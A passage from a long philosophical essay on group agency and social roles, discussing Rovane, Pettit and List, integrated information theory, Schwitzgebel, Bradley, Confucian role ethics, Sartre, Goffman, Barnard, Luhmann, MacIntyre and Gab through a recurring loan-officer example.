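Rovane's main example is a philosophy department that has to decide what to require of its PhD students. When her own department, at Columbia University, re-examined its requirements, some of her colleagues wanted students to learn one foreign language and others wanted two. Some wanted a serious logic requirement. Some wanted students to study philosophy from before the twentieth century, while others would have accepted early analytic philosophy and phenomenology. Opinions about examinations varied similarly. Rovane and some others wanted no standard requirement except the dissertation.

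The department could have voted on each proposal. But people who vote the same way often have different reasons, so they may disagree on the next vote. Suppose the language requirement passes because some professors want students to read Kant in German and others think that difficult subjects are good for young people. A demanding logic course then fails because the first group sees no use for it. The resulting list might not make sense as a whole.

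The department could instead vote on complete, consistent packages. That would remove the inconsistency but still not give the department a reason for its choice. If a student asked the director of graduate studies why she had to learn German, the director could say only that most of the faculty had voted for it, for various reasons. Attaching a written rationale to each package would help only if the department also let the rationale guide its later decisions on the subject. It would then have to accept whatever conclusions its reasons supported, instead of merely counting opinions.

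So Rovane recommends pooling. Members bring whatever considerations they think relevant, and together they work out what follows from all of them. On foreign languages, for example, the Columbia department had to deal with these:

- Students should not have to rely on what is available in English.
- A certificate in a language is of doubtful use unless the standard is very high.
- A high standard takes a lot of time away from philosophy.
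- The higher the standard, the fewer languages the department can require.
- If it requires only one, students remain cut off from work in all the others, which was the original complaint.

The department's decision about this has to fit its other decisions. If a language certificate is useless below a high standard, the department has to ask whether the same goes for logic, and if not, why not. Rovane says she would have set all these matters aside if she had been dictator of the department, but as a member she helped to think them through. She also points out that pooling doesn't require the members to agree beforehand on their premises, which they can't even know until the meeting starts. A department that proceeds like this avoids the discursive dilemma, since it never derives its view from a count of votes.

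The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a purer case. General Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they had to talk, because nobody could tell what one team's results meant without knowing the others'. He also told the scientists not to come to joint meetings with their conclusions already drawn and try to persuade their colleagues. Rovane says it would have been outlandish for them to settle their questions by a vote. They needed to find out what all the results implied together, and no single scientist could do this, partly because some didn't know the others' findings and partly because some disagreed with them.

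Of Rovane's two examples, the Manhattan Project shows more clearly why a group might have to reason as one. But it is not a very good example of a member losing part of her point of view, since a physicist who has followed the pooled argument will usually come to believe its conclusion herself. The Columbia department is a better example, because Rovane could help to reach the best version of a language requirement and still think that there should be none.

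### What is left of the member

According to Rovane, when she goes into a department meeting, part of the thinking done with her brain is done from the department's point of view, and these thoughts are "literally not mine". In this rational fragmentation, the rest of her thoughts, such as those about her research, her marriage and her summer plans, make up a separate point of view, which the department doesn't deliberate from and has no reason to.

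Rovane also means the talk of size literally. The department takes up more space than a human being because the thoughts that make up its point of view occur in many bodies. The agent who pursues her private projects takes up less than a whole human life.

Rovane denies that a person in this condition must be irrational because she reasons towards a decision that she would have opposed. The person may think it good that the department exists, better that it should reason than merely vote, and better that it should reason from everyone's considerations than take orders from any one member, including her. She therefore has grounds for giving up some of her own thinking. Her relation to the department is then much like her relation to another person. A parent may have reason to help a child master ballet without having any reason to master ballet herself. Similarly, the agent who has Rovane's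 private projects may help the department without adopting its ends.

One possible exception is a political community imagined by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which exists only to protect its citizens' life and liberty. Each citizen can work out separately, from her own interests, why she should want what the community wants. Rovane accepts that such a community would leave its citizens whole individuals, although she isn't certain that it is possible or that it would really be a group agent. Five neighbours who run a car together only so that each can get to work seem closer to Rousseau's case than a university is. An orchestra or a team of scientists may pursue a project because the music or the science is worth doing, in which case the group's goal is not simply a means to its members' own goals.

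Rovane points out that her view has uncomfortable political consequences. Liberals usually defend individual rights with arguments that apply to anyone who can understand them and claim rights on her own behalf. If some groups can do this, it is hard to deny them rights. A human being who never formed a human-size point of view would also seem to have no claim to rights. Rovane presents this as a problem for liberalism, and suggests that its defenders may have to argue that human-size agents are worth creating, perhaps because people are happiest when they live highly individual lives. Someone else might reasonably treat it as a reason to doubt her account of agency, since most of us think babies have rights and don't base that opinion on whether they have long-term projects.

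### Whether the loan officer would count

Rovane argues only that people are capable of forming group agents of this kind. Her argument would hold even if nobody had ever formed one, though she thinks some actual groups may qualify. In the earlier paper she adds that she isn't offering a realistic model of most political decision-making, or of decision-making in any very large group. The further a group's practice is from pooled deliberation, the less clear our grounds are for calling the group an agent. Rovane (2006) writes in *Why do individuals matter?* that whenever people take part in a joint endeavour, they achieve to some degree the kind of unity that an individual person has.

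She does not discuss employees who apply a fixed rule, but we can work out roughly what her account implies about them. The loan officer likes the baker's plan, but the bank gives her no way to put this opinion into a pool for anyone to weigh. Nobody is deliberating at her desk, so she isn't deliberating from the bank's point of view.

The credit committee that wrote the rule is a better candidate for a group agent. If its members took three separate votes, as imagined earlier, their procedure would not meet her standard. But if they spent an afternoon working out what all their information about new businesses implied, they might have formed a small group agent, and some of the thinking each member did might not have been his or her own.

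Rovane thinks that a group's life includes its actions as well as its thoughts, so if the bank did have a point of view, the officer's refusal letter might be the bank's action and not hers. But the ballet example suggests a simpler description, in which she helps the bank for her own reasons and remains one agent. On Rovane's account, the people who think hardest on an organisation's behalf are the most likely to be fragmented, whereas people who worry about losing themselves in an organisation tend to imagine a clerk who follows rules without thinking.

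In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) objects that a commitment to rationality can't tell us who belongs to a group. A political party includes the people who do its necessary work, but presumably not a voter who merely urges her friends to support it, though both may be strongly committed to the party's cause. He also thinks that beliefs people hold on a group's behalf are still not the group's beliefs. Rovane could answer that membership depends on which thoughts the group takes up, not on how anyone feels about the group. But if someone at the Columbia meeting had read out a letter from a former student, the letter would have added a consideration to the pool, and it would be odd if this made the student part of the department during the meeting.

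Lewis-Martin's own test is whether a group consists of activities that depend on one another to keep going. At a university, lecturers need students to teach, students need administrators to enrol them, and everyone needs the payroll. By this test the loan officer is probably part of the bank, since lending pays for the other departments and they make lending possible. But he thinks that plants and bacteria are agents too, so a group can pass the test without having any thoughts. The officer could therefore be fully part of the bank without any part of her mind belonging to it.

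### People who walk out

Some of the scientists on the Manhattan Project developed political doubts about building an atomic bomb, and some felt obliged to leave. This seems to support Pettit and List. If a member can always withdraw her contribution when she disapproves of the group's actions, it seems that the contribution was hers all along and that she is responsible for it.

Rovane raises this objection herself and makes three points in reply. When people leave a group to keep their consciences clean, the group often carries on behaving just as badly without them. We also lose sight of the agent that acted, whose reasons were not any member's reasons, if we concentrate on what each member contributed. Finally, members have no intentional control over what the group agent does, just as one person has none over what another does.

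These are good reasons for holding groups responsible, and the first seems especially hard to deny, since a bank can generally replace a loan officer within a month. But they don't show that the member is not responsible as well. A getaway driver can't control what happens inside the bank, and we still blame him for driving. Another difficulty is that when a physicist resigned, the smaller agent, the one with the private conscience, stopped some of the group agent's thinking. It could do this at any moment by walking out, but the group could not stop the physicist's private thoughts in the same way. Pettit would say that this is what he meant by the priority of the natural person. Rovane might reply that a landlord can evict a tenant without being the author of what the tenant writes. That seems right, but unlike the landlord, who writes none of the tenant's work, the physicist did some of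 the group's thinking.

Another objection is to Rovane's claim that an agent is always the product of effort and will. It seems that someone must already exist to make the effort. If human beings are these original agents, then they are natural persons after all, and groups are things they make.

She replies that human beings are born with a capacity to deliberate, and that this capacity can be exercised without anyone already being there to exercise it. A child first deliberates when she begins to treat two thoughts as things to take into account together, and her point of view comes into existence as she carries on. The capacity doesn't require the child to include everything in her own life in that point of view, or to exclude everything in other people's. This is at least coherent, and we don't suppose that a baby must contain a walker who decides to take the first step. But it is more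 convincing for infants than for the Columbia professors, who had careers and families and could already deliberate about their lives as wholes by the time their department met. The effort that created the department's point of view was, at least at first, the effort of people who were already agents of roughly human size.

### A more modest description of the meeting

Rovane says that to deliberate with her colleagues, a member has to "bracket" what we would naturally call her individual perspective. The word suggests another description of the case, in which members only set their preferences aside. Similarly, a judge who has heard a confession and ruled it inadmissible has to reach a verdict without relying on it. She may be certain that the man is guilty and still acquit him. Nobody thinks this makes her two agents. She has one point of view, which includes a belief about the confession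 and a belief that she ought not to use it here.

Rovane's account of her own reasons fits this description well. She lets the department's considerations guide her because she thinks it is good for the department to exist and reason. That is a judgment about what is best given everything she believes, including that the requirements are a mistake. It looks like the judgment of a single human-sized agent who has decided how to behave at a meeting.

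Rovane has a reply to this. We often imagine how things look to someone else, for example when we try to show a friend that he has gone wrong by his own standards. Rovane says that group deliberation uses the same ability but is not imaginary, because it ends in a real decision by the group. But the judge's reasoning also ends in a real verdict, so this doesn't separate the two cases. It might help more to ask who has to correct a mistake. Suppose that a week after the meeting someone notices that the decision about logic contradicts the decision about languages. The department has to change something, but Rovane, who favours neither requirement, may have nothing to change in her own views. Here the inconsistency does seem to be the department's. But if it arose because she misread her notes and misled everybody, she would surely think that she had reasoned badly, and her colleagues would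 agree.

Pettit and List call it "little short of comic" to suppose that several identities speak with voices of their own inside each of us. Rovane calls any laughter on their part nervous. She agrees that a single agent can't contain several voices, since that is part of what it means to be a single agent. They disagree about whether a human being has to be a single agent.

The modest description seems sufficient for a department meeting, and it posits fewer agents. It is harder to apply to the groups that Rovane mentions as demanding more of people than a philosophy department does, such as military units and political movements. To set a preference aside, a person needs a standpoint of her own from which she decides to do so and to which she returns, and someone who has spent twenty years in a movement may no longer have much of one.

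### Whether a whole and its parts can both be conscious

Rovane's view is about deliberation rather than experience. She distinguishes the deliberative point of view from the one from which a person is conscious of things, and from the bodily one from which an animal sees and moves. Human beings ordinarily acquire the last two as they grow up. In the Columbia meeting, every professor kept a separate stream of consciousness, and the department reasoned through their conversation. A member can therefore be conscious of a thought in the same way that she is conscious of her own, even though it belongs to someone else.

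Other philosophers have asked whether a group could itself be conscious, and what would happen to its members if it were. Most of them start from a rule meant to exclude conscious groups. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, proposes that being in pain is a functional state. Roughly, a creature is in pain because of how its inputs, inner states and behaviour are connected, whatever it is made of. An octopus can therefore feel pain although its brain is very different from ours. But if only this organisation matters, a swarm of bees might have it too, and would then feel pain. Putnam excludes this by adding the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that makes a thing capable of pain.

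Under Putnam's condition, the loan officer can still feel pain, so the bank she is part of can't. Putnam gives no argument for the condition beyond saying what he wants it to exclude. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out a strange consequence. If extremely small conscious creatures got into your head and each took over the work of one neuron, you would go on talking and behaving exactly as before, and you would say that you felt fine. But by Putnam's condition you could no longer feel anything, because you would now have parts that could.

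### The exclusion postulate

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. The theory's measure of integration, Φ (phi), reflects how much the parts of a system do together that they would not do separately. Under its exclusion postulate, when systems overlap or one lies inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and the others have no experience at all. The postulate could therefore support the view that members lose their individuality or count against it, depending on whether the organisation or its members have the higher Φ.

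The table uses invented values to show what happens as two people, each with a Φ of 50, become more closely connected.

| | Each person | The pair | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| They chat over lunch | 50 | 2 | Both people |
| A thick cable joins their brains | 50 | 49 | Both people |
| An engineer adds one more wire | 50 | 51 | Only the pair |

The pair's Φ isn't the sum of the two people's values, so it isn't 100. It would be zero if the two people had no effect on each other, however clever they both were. In the last row, one new subject of experience replaces two, although each person's own value is unchanged.

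For real organisations, the theory probably doesn't imply that members lose consciousness. People at a bank exchange emails and forms, which connect them far more loosely than the cells of a single brain are connected. The bank's Φ is therefore probably much lower than that of anyone who works there, in which case all the staff are conscious and the bank isn't. This is an inference, because nobody can calculate Φ in practice for a brain, let alone for a bank. The theory does imply that an organisation could in principle become so closely integrated that its Φ exceeded that of its members. Under the exclusion postulate, they would then have no experiences of any kind, whereas Rovane's department takes over only some of a member's thoughts.

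The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), he imagines a huge election with many ballot questions, organised so that the voters together integrate more information than any one of their brains. The theory seems to imply that all the voters would lose consciousness. This would have to happen at an exact point, when the group began to integrate more information than any one brain. One postal vote could therefore end every voter's experience at once, while they all carried on talking and insisting that they were awake.

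Tononi defends the postulate partly by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to, and partly by saying it would be absurd for two people in conversation to produce a further consciousness. Schwitzgebel doubts that Tononi is entitled to dismiss this so easily, since Tononi accepts that a photodiode, a simple light detector, could have a tiny amount of consciousness. Occam's razor is also difficult to apply to wholes and parts. We don't usually say that hydrogen atoms are unnecessary because we already believe in protons and electrons. In an earlier blog post, *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, Schwitzgebel (2012) complains that the postulate replaces one set of odd results with another. It also gives up the attractive principle that creatures with similar behaviour, abilities and evolutionary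 histories shouldn't differ completely in whether they are conscious.

Schwitzgebel thinks that a conscious whole can have conscious parts. He imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The aliens learn our languages, take jobs, marry and appreciate Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists, who believe that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, should accept that these aliens are conscious, even if the insects are conscious too or have small gaps between them. But then it is difficult to see why a country couldn't be conscious just because it consists of separate people. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, argues that the United States monitors itself, processes information in complicated ways and pursues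 goals, and so meets every plausible materialist test for consciousness.

He offers this as a conditional claim, and readers may well take it as a reason to doubt materialism or the tests. The step from the aliens to the country seems the weakest, because the aliens tell us how it feels to be without a body, whereas people with feelings of their own write everything a government says. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, tries to block the conclusion with a more careful rule against conscious wholes that have conscious parts. But if Schwitzgebel is right, the citizens lose nothing, because the country's experiences would be additional to theirs. A conscious bank and its loan officer, for example, could each be unaware of what the other felt.

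All these theories assume a definite number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that there may not be one, because the processes that underlie consciousness are so complex that some cases could be indeterminate between one subject and two, or between one and none. If so, when the engineer joins two brains wire by wire, there may be no particular wire that turns two people into one.

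## How far a role makes the person who fills it

Pettit and Rovane start with a person who already has her own point of view, and ask what happens to it when she joins a group. Other philosophers doubt that she could have a point of view without first being somebody's daughter, pupil and neighbour. If they are right, a bank that employs her can't take away her individuality by giving her a role, because whatever individuality she has came from earlier roles.

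### A station and its duties

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley sets out a version of this idea in "My Station and Its Duties", the fifth essay in his *Ethical Studies* (1876). He argues against the belief that a society is a collection of people who could each have been much the same without it. Bradley imagines taking away everything an ordinary Englishman shares with other people. The Englishman would lose his language, and most of his thoughts with it. He would also lose his habits and his idea of a decent life, which he picked up from his family and his country before he was old enough to choose. Bradley thinks that what remained would not be an Englishman, or even a man.

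Bradley concluded that if a man's relations to others are part of what he is, he can find out what he ought to do by looking at his place among them, as a parent, a citizen or a tradesman. The loan officer, for example, can look up most of her duties. Bradley thought this more useful than the advice to maximise pleasure or to do one's duty for duty's sake, neither of which tells anyone what to do on a given day.

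According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley's Moral and Political Philosophy*, readers long took the essay for Bradley's own position and thought he had borrowed it from Hegel's picture of society as an organism. But Bradley objects to that position in the same essay. A man's community may be rotten, and then filling a place in it well won't make him good. He may also know enough about other countries and centuries to see that his own society falls short. In the next essay Bradley adds that an artist or scientist can have a duty to make something beautiful or discover something true, and that this is not simply a duty to other people. So he seems to have thought that roles supply most of a person and most of her duties, but that she can still judge them by an ideal that goes beyond them.

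### "I am my roles"

Two American philosophers, Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, find a more thorough version in the early Confucians. In *Rights-Bearing Individuals and Role-Bearing Persons*, Rosemont (1991) imagines asking the ghost of Confucius "Who am I?" The ghost would answer that he is obviously the son of Henry senior and Sally Rosemont, and a son before anything else. He is also a husband, a father, a grandfather, a neighbour, a teacher to his students and a student to his teachers. Rosemont writes "I am my roles" and won't say that he "plays" them. An actor who plays Hamlet can go home afterwards as someone else, but Rosemont thinks he has no separate self to return to after being a son.

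The roles also affect one another. Rosemont says that if his wife died, a bachelor friend might invite him on a three-month cruise, which the friend would never do while Rosemont was married. Being Samantha's father affects what kind of husband he is, and it relates him to Samantha's teachers and perhaps one day to her husband's parents. Rosemont thinks that once we have described all these roles and their connections, we have described a unique person, with "few discernible loose threads" from which to make a separate, freely choosing self.

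The word "few" still allows for some, but later statements of the view are stronger. *On Confucian Role Ethics* quotes Ames and Rosemont (2011), who describe human beings as persons "constituted by the roles they live rather than as individual selves". According to Bockover, in *Self and Social Roles as Chimeras*, Rosemont came to call the independent self a chimera. Ames (2010), in *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, contrasts human "beings" with human "becomings". The Greeks asked what a human being is, and often answered that it is a soul, complete from the start, while the Confucians asked how someone becomes fully human, which takes a lifetime and requires other people.

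Rosemont argues that because classical Chinese had no words that correspond to "autonomy", "individual", "choice" or "rights", it is at least possible to think carefully about how to live without them. He also argues that a rational, self-interested individual won't help to clean the streets of New York, since he will enjoy clean streets whether or not he helped. If everyone is like that, the streets stay filthy, though families and neighbours might manage to clean them. This is a good argument against selfishness but a weaker one against individuals, because someone could be an individual apart from all her roles and still be public-spirited.

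Rosemont also says that a change in his roles would "literally" make him a different person. Suppose the loan officer borrows a hundred pounds from her sister in March and marries in April. Rosemont's claim implies that the borrower no longer exists, though her sister would still expect her to repay the money. A defender of role ethics could reply that the person is the whole life, and that the single woman and the wife are stages of it. On that view she still owes the money, and the view fits Ames's talk of becoming. But it also implies that if she had stayed single, the life would have been somebody else's, and most people think they could have married someone different, or nobody. Rosemont's examples support the milder claim that marriage changes people a great deal.

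Someone who consists of her roles may also be unable to find fault with them. *Role Ethics and Criticism* considers a "simple role ethics" in which people need only act like others in the same role. On this view, if every official in a district takes bribes, a new official should too. Confucius plainly disagreed, since in the *Analects*, the main collection of his sayings, he expects a son to object gently when his parents go wrong. Ames and Rosemont could therefore say that each role has a standard for filling it well, which everyone now in the role may be failing to meet. That would give the new official a reason to refuse bribes. But when the role itself is wicked, as a slave-driver's is, the reason to object would have to come from another of the person's roles or from outside her roles.

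### The waiter and the wooden horse

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre describes a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and too precise. The man bends towards the customers a little too eagerly and carries his tray like a tightrope walker. Sartre concludes that he is playing at being a waiter, and that the public expects this performance from people who serve it. He gives the example of a grocer who offends his customers by daydreaming, because he isn't wholly a grocer.

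On the usual reading, the waiter wants to be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell. The inkwell doesn't have to do anything to remain one. The waiter has to get up at five, sweep the floor and start the coffee, and on any morning he could stay in bed and lose his job. By behaving as if his job settled what he does, he hides from himself the fact that he is choosing to do it. Sartre calls this kind of self-deception bad faith. (Some readers doubt that the waiter is deceiving himself, since a man who overacts so visibly may know perfectly well that he is acting.)

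Sartre accepts that the man is a waiter and not a diplomat, but denies that being a waiter determines his choices. The loan officer would be in bad faith if she told the baker that she had no choice, because she could break the rule or resign, and she chooses each day to do neither.

Most people are less absorbed in their work than the waiter, and the sociologist Erving Goffman noticed how often they show it. In a 1961 essay, he describes children on a merry-go-round. A child of three or four rides the wooden horse in earnest, but by five or so, many children lean back, let go or pull faces to show that there is more to them than riding it. In *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, the philosopher Max Gab quotes Goffman's definition of this "role distance" as a "pointed separateness" that a person expresses between himself and his supposed role.

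Goffman didn't think role distance proved Sartre right by revealing a self that has no role. He argued that when people draw back from one role, they usually do it in the name of some other identity that society has given them. The child who lets go of the horse is showing that he is a big boy now, and he learned from other people what big boys do. Goffman also watched surgeons, who joked during operations. The surgeon jokes as one of the boys, and Goffman noticed that the jokes often helped the surgery by keeping a nervous junior calm.

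### Where the two sides disagree

Sartre and the Confucians agree that people are not born with a finished character, and that no one is only a waiter. Rosemont would want to know about the waiter's parents, children and neighbours before saying who he is. Sartre and the Confucians disagree about what, if anything, a complete list of a person's roles leaves out.

According to Rosemont, a list of the loan officer's roles leaves out very little. She may dislike the two-year rule because she is the daughter of a shopkeeper who never kept proper books, in which case she is judging one of her roles from the standpoint of another. Sartre would say that being a shopkeeper's daughter doesn't settle anything either. She still has to decide whether to let it count, and she would be in bad faith again if she claimed that her upbringing left her no choice. So the list leaves out that she has to make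 this decision about every role on it.

A person's ability to step back from any of her roles doesn't show that she has a self that stands apart from all of them. She may be able to criticise each role from within another, yet have no position from which to criticise them all together. Similarly, sailors at sea can replace any plank of their ship while standing on the others, but they can't replace all the planks at once.

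Bradley and Rosemont are open to a similar complaint. A person may owe her language, tastes and conscience to other people without consisting of her relations to them, just as a loaf owes everything to the baker but doesn't contain him. Rosemont's friend invites the new widower on a cruise because the man's role has changed, but he is inviting the man he has known for years. The Confucians, on Rosemont's account, also talk of will and resolve where we would talk of choice, which raises the question of who does the resolving. Sartre seems to be right that a person has to decide, and Rosemont seems to be right that nearly everything she decides with comes from other people.

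The disagreement matters less in the loan officer's case than it may seem to. If she consists of all her roles, she is still a sister and a neighbour while she is at work, so she can't be reduced to her job there. Role ethics gives a reason to deny that she was ever a self-sufficient individual, but no reason to think that working for the bank makes her less of one than she is outside work.

### Organisations with no people in them

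Organisation theorists sometimes claim that organisations don't contain people. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, defined a formal organisation in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) as a system of consciously coordinated activities or forces of two or more persons, so the system consists of the activities rather than the people. By this definition, even the baker contributes to the bank when he fills in its form, because filling it in is one of the activities that make up lending.

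Barnard says that everyone who takes part in an organisation has a double personality, an organisation personality and an individual one. When five men move a stone together, one may think that the job helps the organisation clear a road and another that it helps build a wall. What the job means to each man personally is separate, and may be his wages. Barnard also noticed that people can usually delegate the decisions they make for an organisation, but not the personal ones. When the loan officer goes on holiday, a colleague can decide about the baker just as well, but can't decide for her whether to go on working at the bank or how many orders she will accept without asking herself whether she agrees with them.

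One of Barnard's own stories shows why a "double personality" is still one person. He remembered a telephone operator at a lonely exchange who had taken the job, against her other inclinations, to support her bedridden mother. From the switchboard she could see the house where her mother lay. One day it caught fire, and she stayed at her post and watched it burn. (Her mother survived.) Barnard admired her courage, though he knew that by other standards she had done wrong. Staying was hard because the woman who had a duty to connect calls also loved her mother. If the duty and the love had belonged to two different people, the one connecting calls would have needed no courage to stay.

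The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further than Barnard. In his later work, an organisation consists of communications, above all communications of decisions, and each builds on earlier ones and provides a basis for later ones. The officer's letter to the baker refers to the two-year rule, the rule goes back to a committee's minutes, and the letter will appear among the refusals in next month's report. Luhmann places the officer's thoughts, and everything else about her, in the organisation's environment, which also includes the weather and the price of flour.

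Luhmann's view is almost the reverse of Rovane's. Rovane thinks some of a member's thoughts can belong to the group, but Luhmann thinks none of them can, because a thought that nobody communicates makes no difference to the chain. If the officer thinks the rule is foolish but doesn't say so, then for Luhmann nothing has happened in the bank.

Luhmann places people outside the organisation because he thinks it consists of communications, much as a conversation consists of remarks and not of speakers. People still exist when they act for an organisation, just as speakers still exist when they talk. He thought that people, as part of the organisation's environment, were important to it, since there would be no communications without people who notice things, remember them and write them down. He even thought that his theory left people more freedom than theories that treat them as parts of society,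 because parts have to fit together and an environment doesn't.

Gab mentions Luhmann's example of a company that makes four-fruit jam. The company would struggle to find enough workers who care deeply about the jam, so it pays its workers wages and does without their enthusiasm. They can keep their enthusiasm for something else, which suggests that they are still individuals while they work for the company.

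### The man who scheduled the trains

Even if a role doesn't replace the person who fills it, she may use it to avoid responsibility. MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a man he calls J, who has learned from childhood that a good person does the duties of his position and doesn't meddle in what is not his concern. J is a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. He works on the railways and rises to a post scheduling passenger and freight trains. As a young man he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly to take no interest, and he got into the habit of not asking. He still didn't ask when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people question him later, he says sincerely that he didn't know, and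 that it was not for someone in his position to know.

"I was doing my job" is sometimes a good answer. MacIntyre describes an examiner who gives a prize to the competitor with the highest marks, though that competitor is also the most arrogant and the prize will make him worse. The examiner ought to ignore this. But a clerk in a lost property office who returns a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid can't excuse himself by saying that his job is to return things. The clerk won't find the difference between these cases in his job description. MacIntyre thinks a moral agent is responsible for being able to tell them apart, and that J never tried.

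People need more than intelligence to tell a sound objection from a private grudge. They have to see themselves as bringing their own character to each of their roles. They also need friends, relatives or colleagues who will criticise their judgments and to whom they owe an explanation, because the distinction is hard to make without them. MacIntyre agrees with Rosemont that roles make up a large part of any life and that people don't relate to them as actors do to their parts. But he thinks individuals show themselves in how they fill their roles and in the history that runs from one role to the next. A person with integrity, in his sense, is the same kind of person at work and at home.

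MacIntyre uses the word compartmentalisation for a social arrangement that makes integrity difficult. Every society has different roles, but in a compartmentalised one each area of life also has its own norms and a different set of people, and there is nowhere to compare those norms and do something about them. In the 1970s he took part in a study of the American electric power industry. Executives tended to answer essentially the same question differently depending on whether they thought they were speaking as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could take seriously the idea that people might use less electricity overall when they spoke as consumers and citizens, but not when they spoke as executives.

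One of his examples is the death of a child in a car crash. For the family, nothing can make up for the loss. The executives of the company that made the car see the death as part of an annual number they consider acceptable given the benefits of selling cars. The family's lawyers can put a price on it from recent jury awards. Someone could go from the graveside to the company and then to the law firm, adopt each attitude in turn, and never notice that they conflict.

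MacIntyre holds J responsible, though it seems unfair to blame people for not using a standpoint outside their roles if they have none. He argues that a divided person has helped to divide himself. A ticket-seller, unlike a ticket machine, has to decide whether to be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless. Once he asks how best to do the job, he is close to asking by what standard to judge it, and whether he should go on doing it in this way. He needs a good deal of self-discipline to stop thinking exactly where his role ends every time. He is therefore refusing to think further, even if he seems unable to, and others who are doing the same help him keep it up. MacIntyre compares them to conspirators who have arranged not to know things. He considers J even more responsible than the power company executives, because J had looked at his way of life as a whole and judged it the best.

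This is convincing about J, who once wanted to know what the trains carried and gave up wanting to know, but less convincing as a claim about everyone who doesn't ask. A loan officer who has never wondered what became of the people she turned down has probably not refused to wonder; the question may never have occurred to her. A man trained from infancy to have no curiosity would have had none to suppress. MacIntyre himself says that we may hold J responsible only if the best standards available to him would have justified him in asking. It is easier to believe that they would have if the cargo was horrible.

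J is not much like the person Rosemont describes, whose roles all affect one another, because J kept his roles apart. If he had let being a father influence his timetables, he might have asked who was on the trains. He might look like a Confucian, as well as a follower of Bradley's essay, because he did the duties of his station.

### What the rules leave to the loan officer

J's superiors wanted nothing about their scheduler to matter except that he did the scheduling. Gab argues that this can't entirely succeed. A role has to suit whoever fills it next, so its description has to be general, and general instructions leave things out. A manager's two bosses may each want a different job done by Friday, when she has time for only one. A government spokeswoman may hear minutes before a press briefing that aliens have invaded, and not know whether the government has a policy on them. A new lecturer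 may know that she must follow the curriculum and set a test, but not whether to be strict or easygoing. All of them have to use their discretion.

More rules would only help for a while, because somebody has to apply them. Gab uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that says "No vehicles in the park". The park keeper has to decide whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The council could add an exception for toys, but then he would have to decide what counts as a toy.

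Trade unions have found out how much organisations depend on employees' discretion. In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and no more. When workers at a Caterpillar plant did this in 1992, for instance by calling in repair staff instead of fixing small faults themselves, they cut production by more than 40 per cent, by one estimate. Taxi drivers have brought traffic in central Paris to a halt by obeying every regulation in their handbook. But discretion can also do damage. Gab imagines a policewoman, ordered to stop suspicious people, who judges people suspicious because of her racial prejudices. She is carrying out her task but harming the social peace that the police are there to protect.

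Gab calls acting in a role "role agency", and he thinks of it as taking up a perspective, which is a set of beliefs, aims and reasons that go with the job and that anyone who holds it can adopt. This differs from imagining how a friend feels, because a role has no mind. A factory clerk whose task is to open the gates at six has that reason to open them on working days but not on his day off. Gab insists that the clerk remains an ordinary individual agent throughout. The clerk need not think in terms of "we", and in a large organisation he may hardly know who "we" are. Whether people in a role really think differently is partly a question for experiments.

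A role can give people powers, as it does the bank's spokesperson, but it can also restrict what they may do. German paramedics, for example, may not give certain injections unless a doctor authorises it, even if they are able to.

People take up the perspective of a role partly by internalising it. They learn the official rules and the unwritten ones, such as which problems to fix without telling anyone. They also have to be able to act on what they know. An experienced firefighter may solve a problem that a panicking novice hasn't yet recognised.

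Gab's other process is idealisation, in which someone asks how an ideal holder of the role would act and tries to do the same. He distinguishes this from role distance. A saleswoman who feels distant from her role may ask whether she wants to be so pushy or the job requires it. When she idealises the role, she asks which parts of how she does the job come only from her. For this she needs a standard she hasn't invented herself, which she may find in colleagues she admires, popular stereotypes or her employer's guidance. Gab's example of such guidance is the appearance code in which Disney World asks employees to avoid anything that is not in the best interest of the "Disney show".

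The policewoman could use this method to discover that her idea of a suspicious person is a prejudice. But Gab admits that the method depends on the ideal. Under apartheid, a South African policewoman who tried to be an ideal officer would have been trying to be a racist. J, too, was probably close to his superiors' ideal of a scheduler. Idealisation helps someone do a job better, but J needed to ask whether he should do his job at all.

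We can test Gab's point about discretion on the loan officer. With the first baker, the rule left the officer little to decide except how to say no. Suppose a second baker applies, a woman who took over her aunt's shop a year ago. She has two years of accounts, but the first year's are her aunt's. The rule requires two years of accounts but doesn't specify whose. The manager is away and the baker needs an answer today. The rulebook doesn't settle the matter, so the decision has to depend on something about the officer.

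When the bank's rules don't settle a case, a loan officer may decide it using knowledge she shares with her colleagues. After ten years at the bank, she may know that the credit committee worries about whether a shop has customers and hardly cares who owned it last year. Any experienced officer there would then approve a loan to a shop with customers and a new owner. She learned what the committee cares about from the bank, so gaps in the rules show that the role needs a person who can judge, but not that she has to judge by anything she brought from outside.

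But suppose experienced officers would split evenly over the aunt's accounts. The decision may then depend on this officer's taste for risk, a bad lunch, or her memory of her father's shop, which did well for thirty years with hardly any books. Her colleagues have the same role and would not all decide as she does, so the difference must come from her. She can discount the lunch by asking what an ideal loan officer would do. Her memory of the shop is harder to deal with, because it may be a bias or it may be the best evidence she has about small shops, and she is unlikely to learn which from the bank's picture of an ideal loan officer.

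## Whose act it is: how courts separate the person from the office

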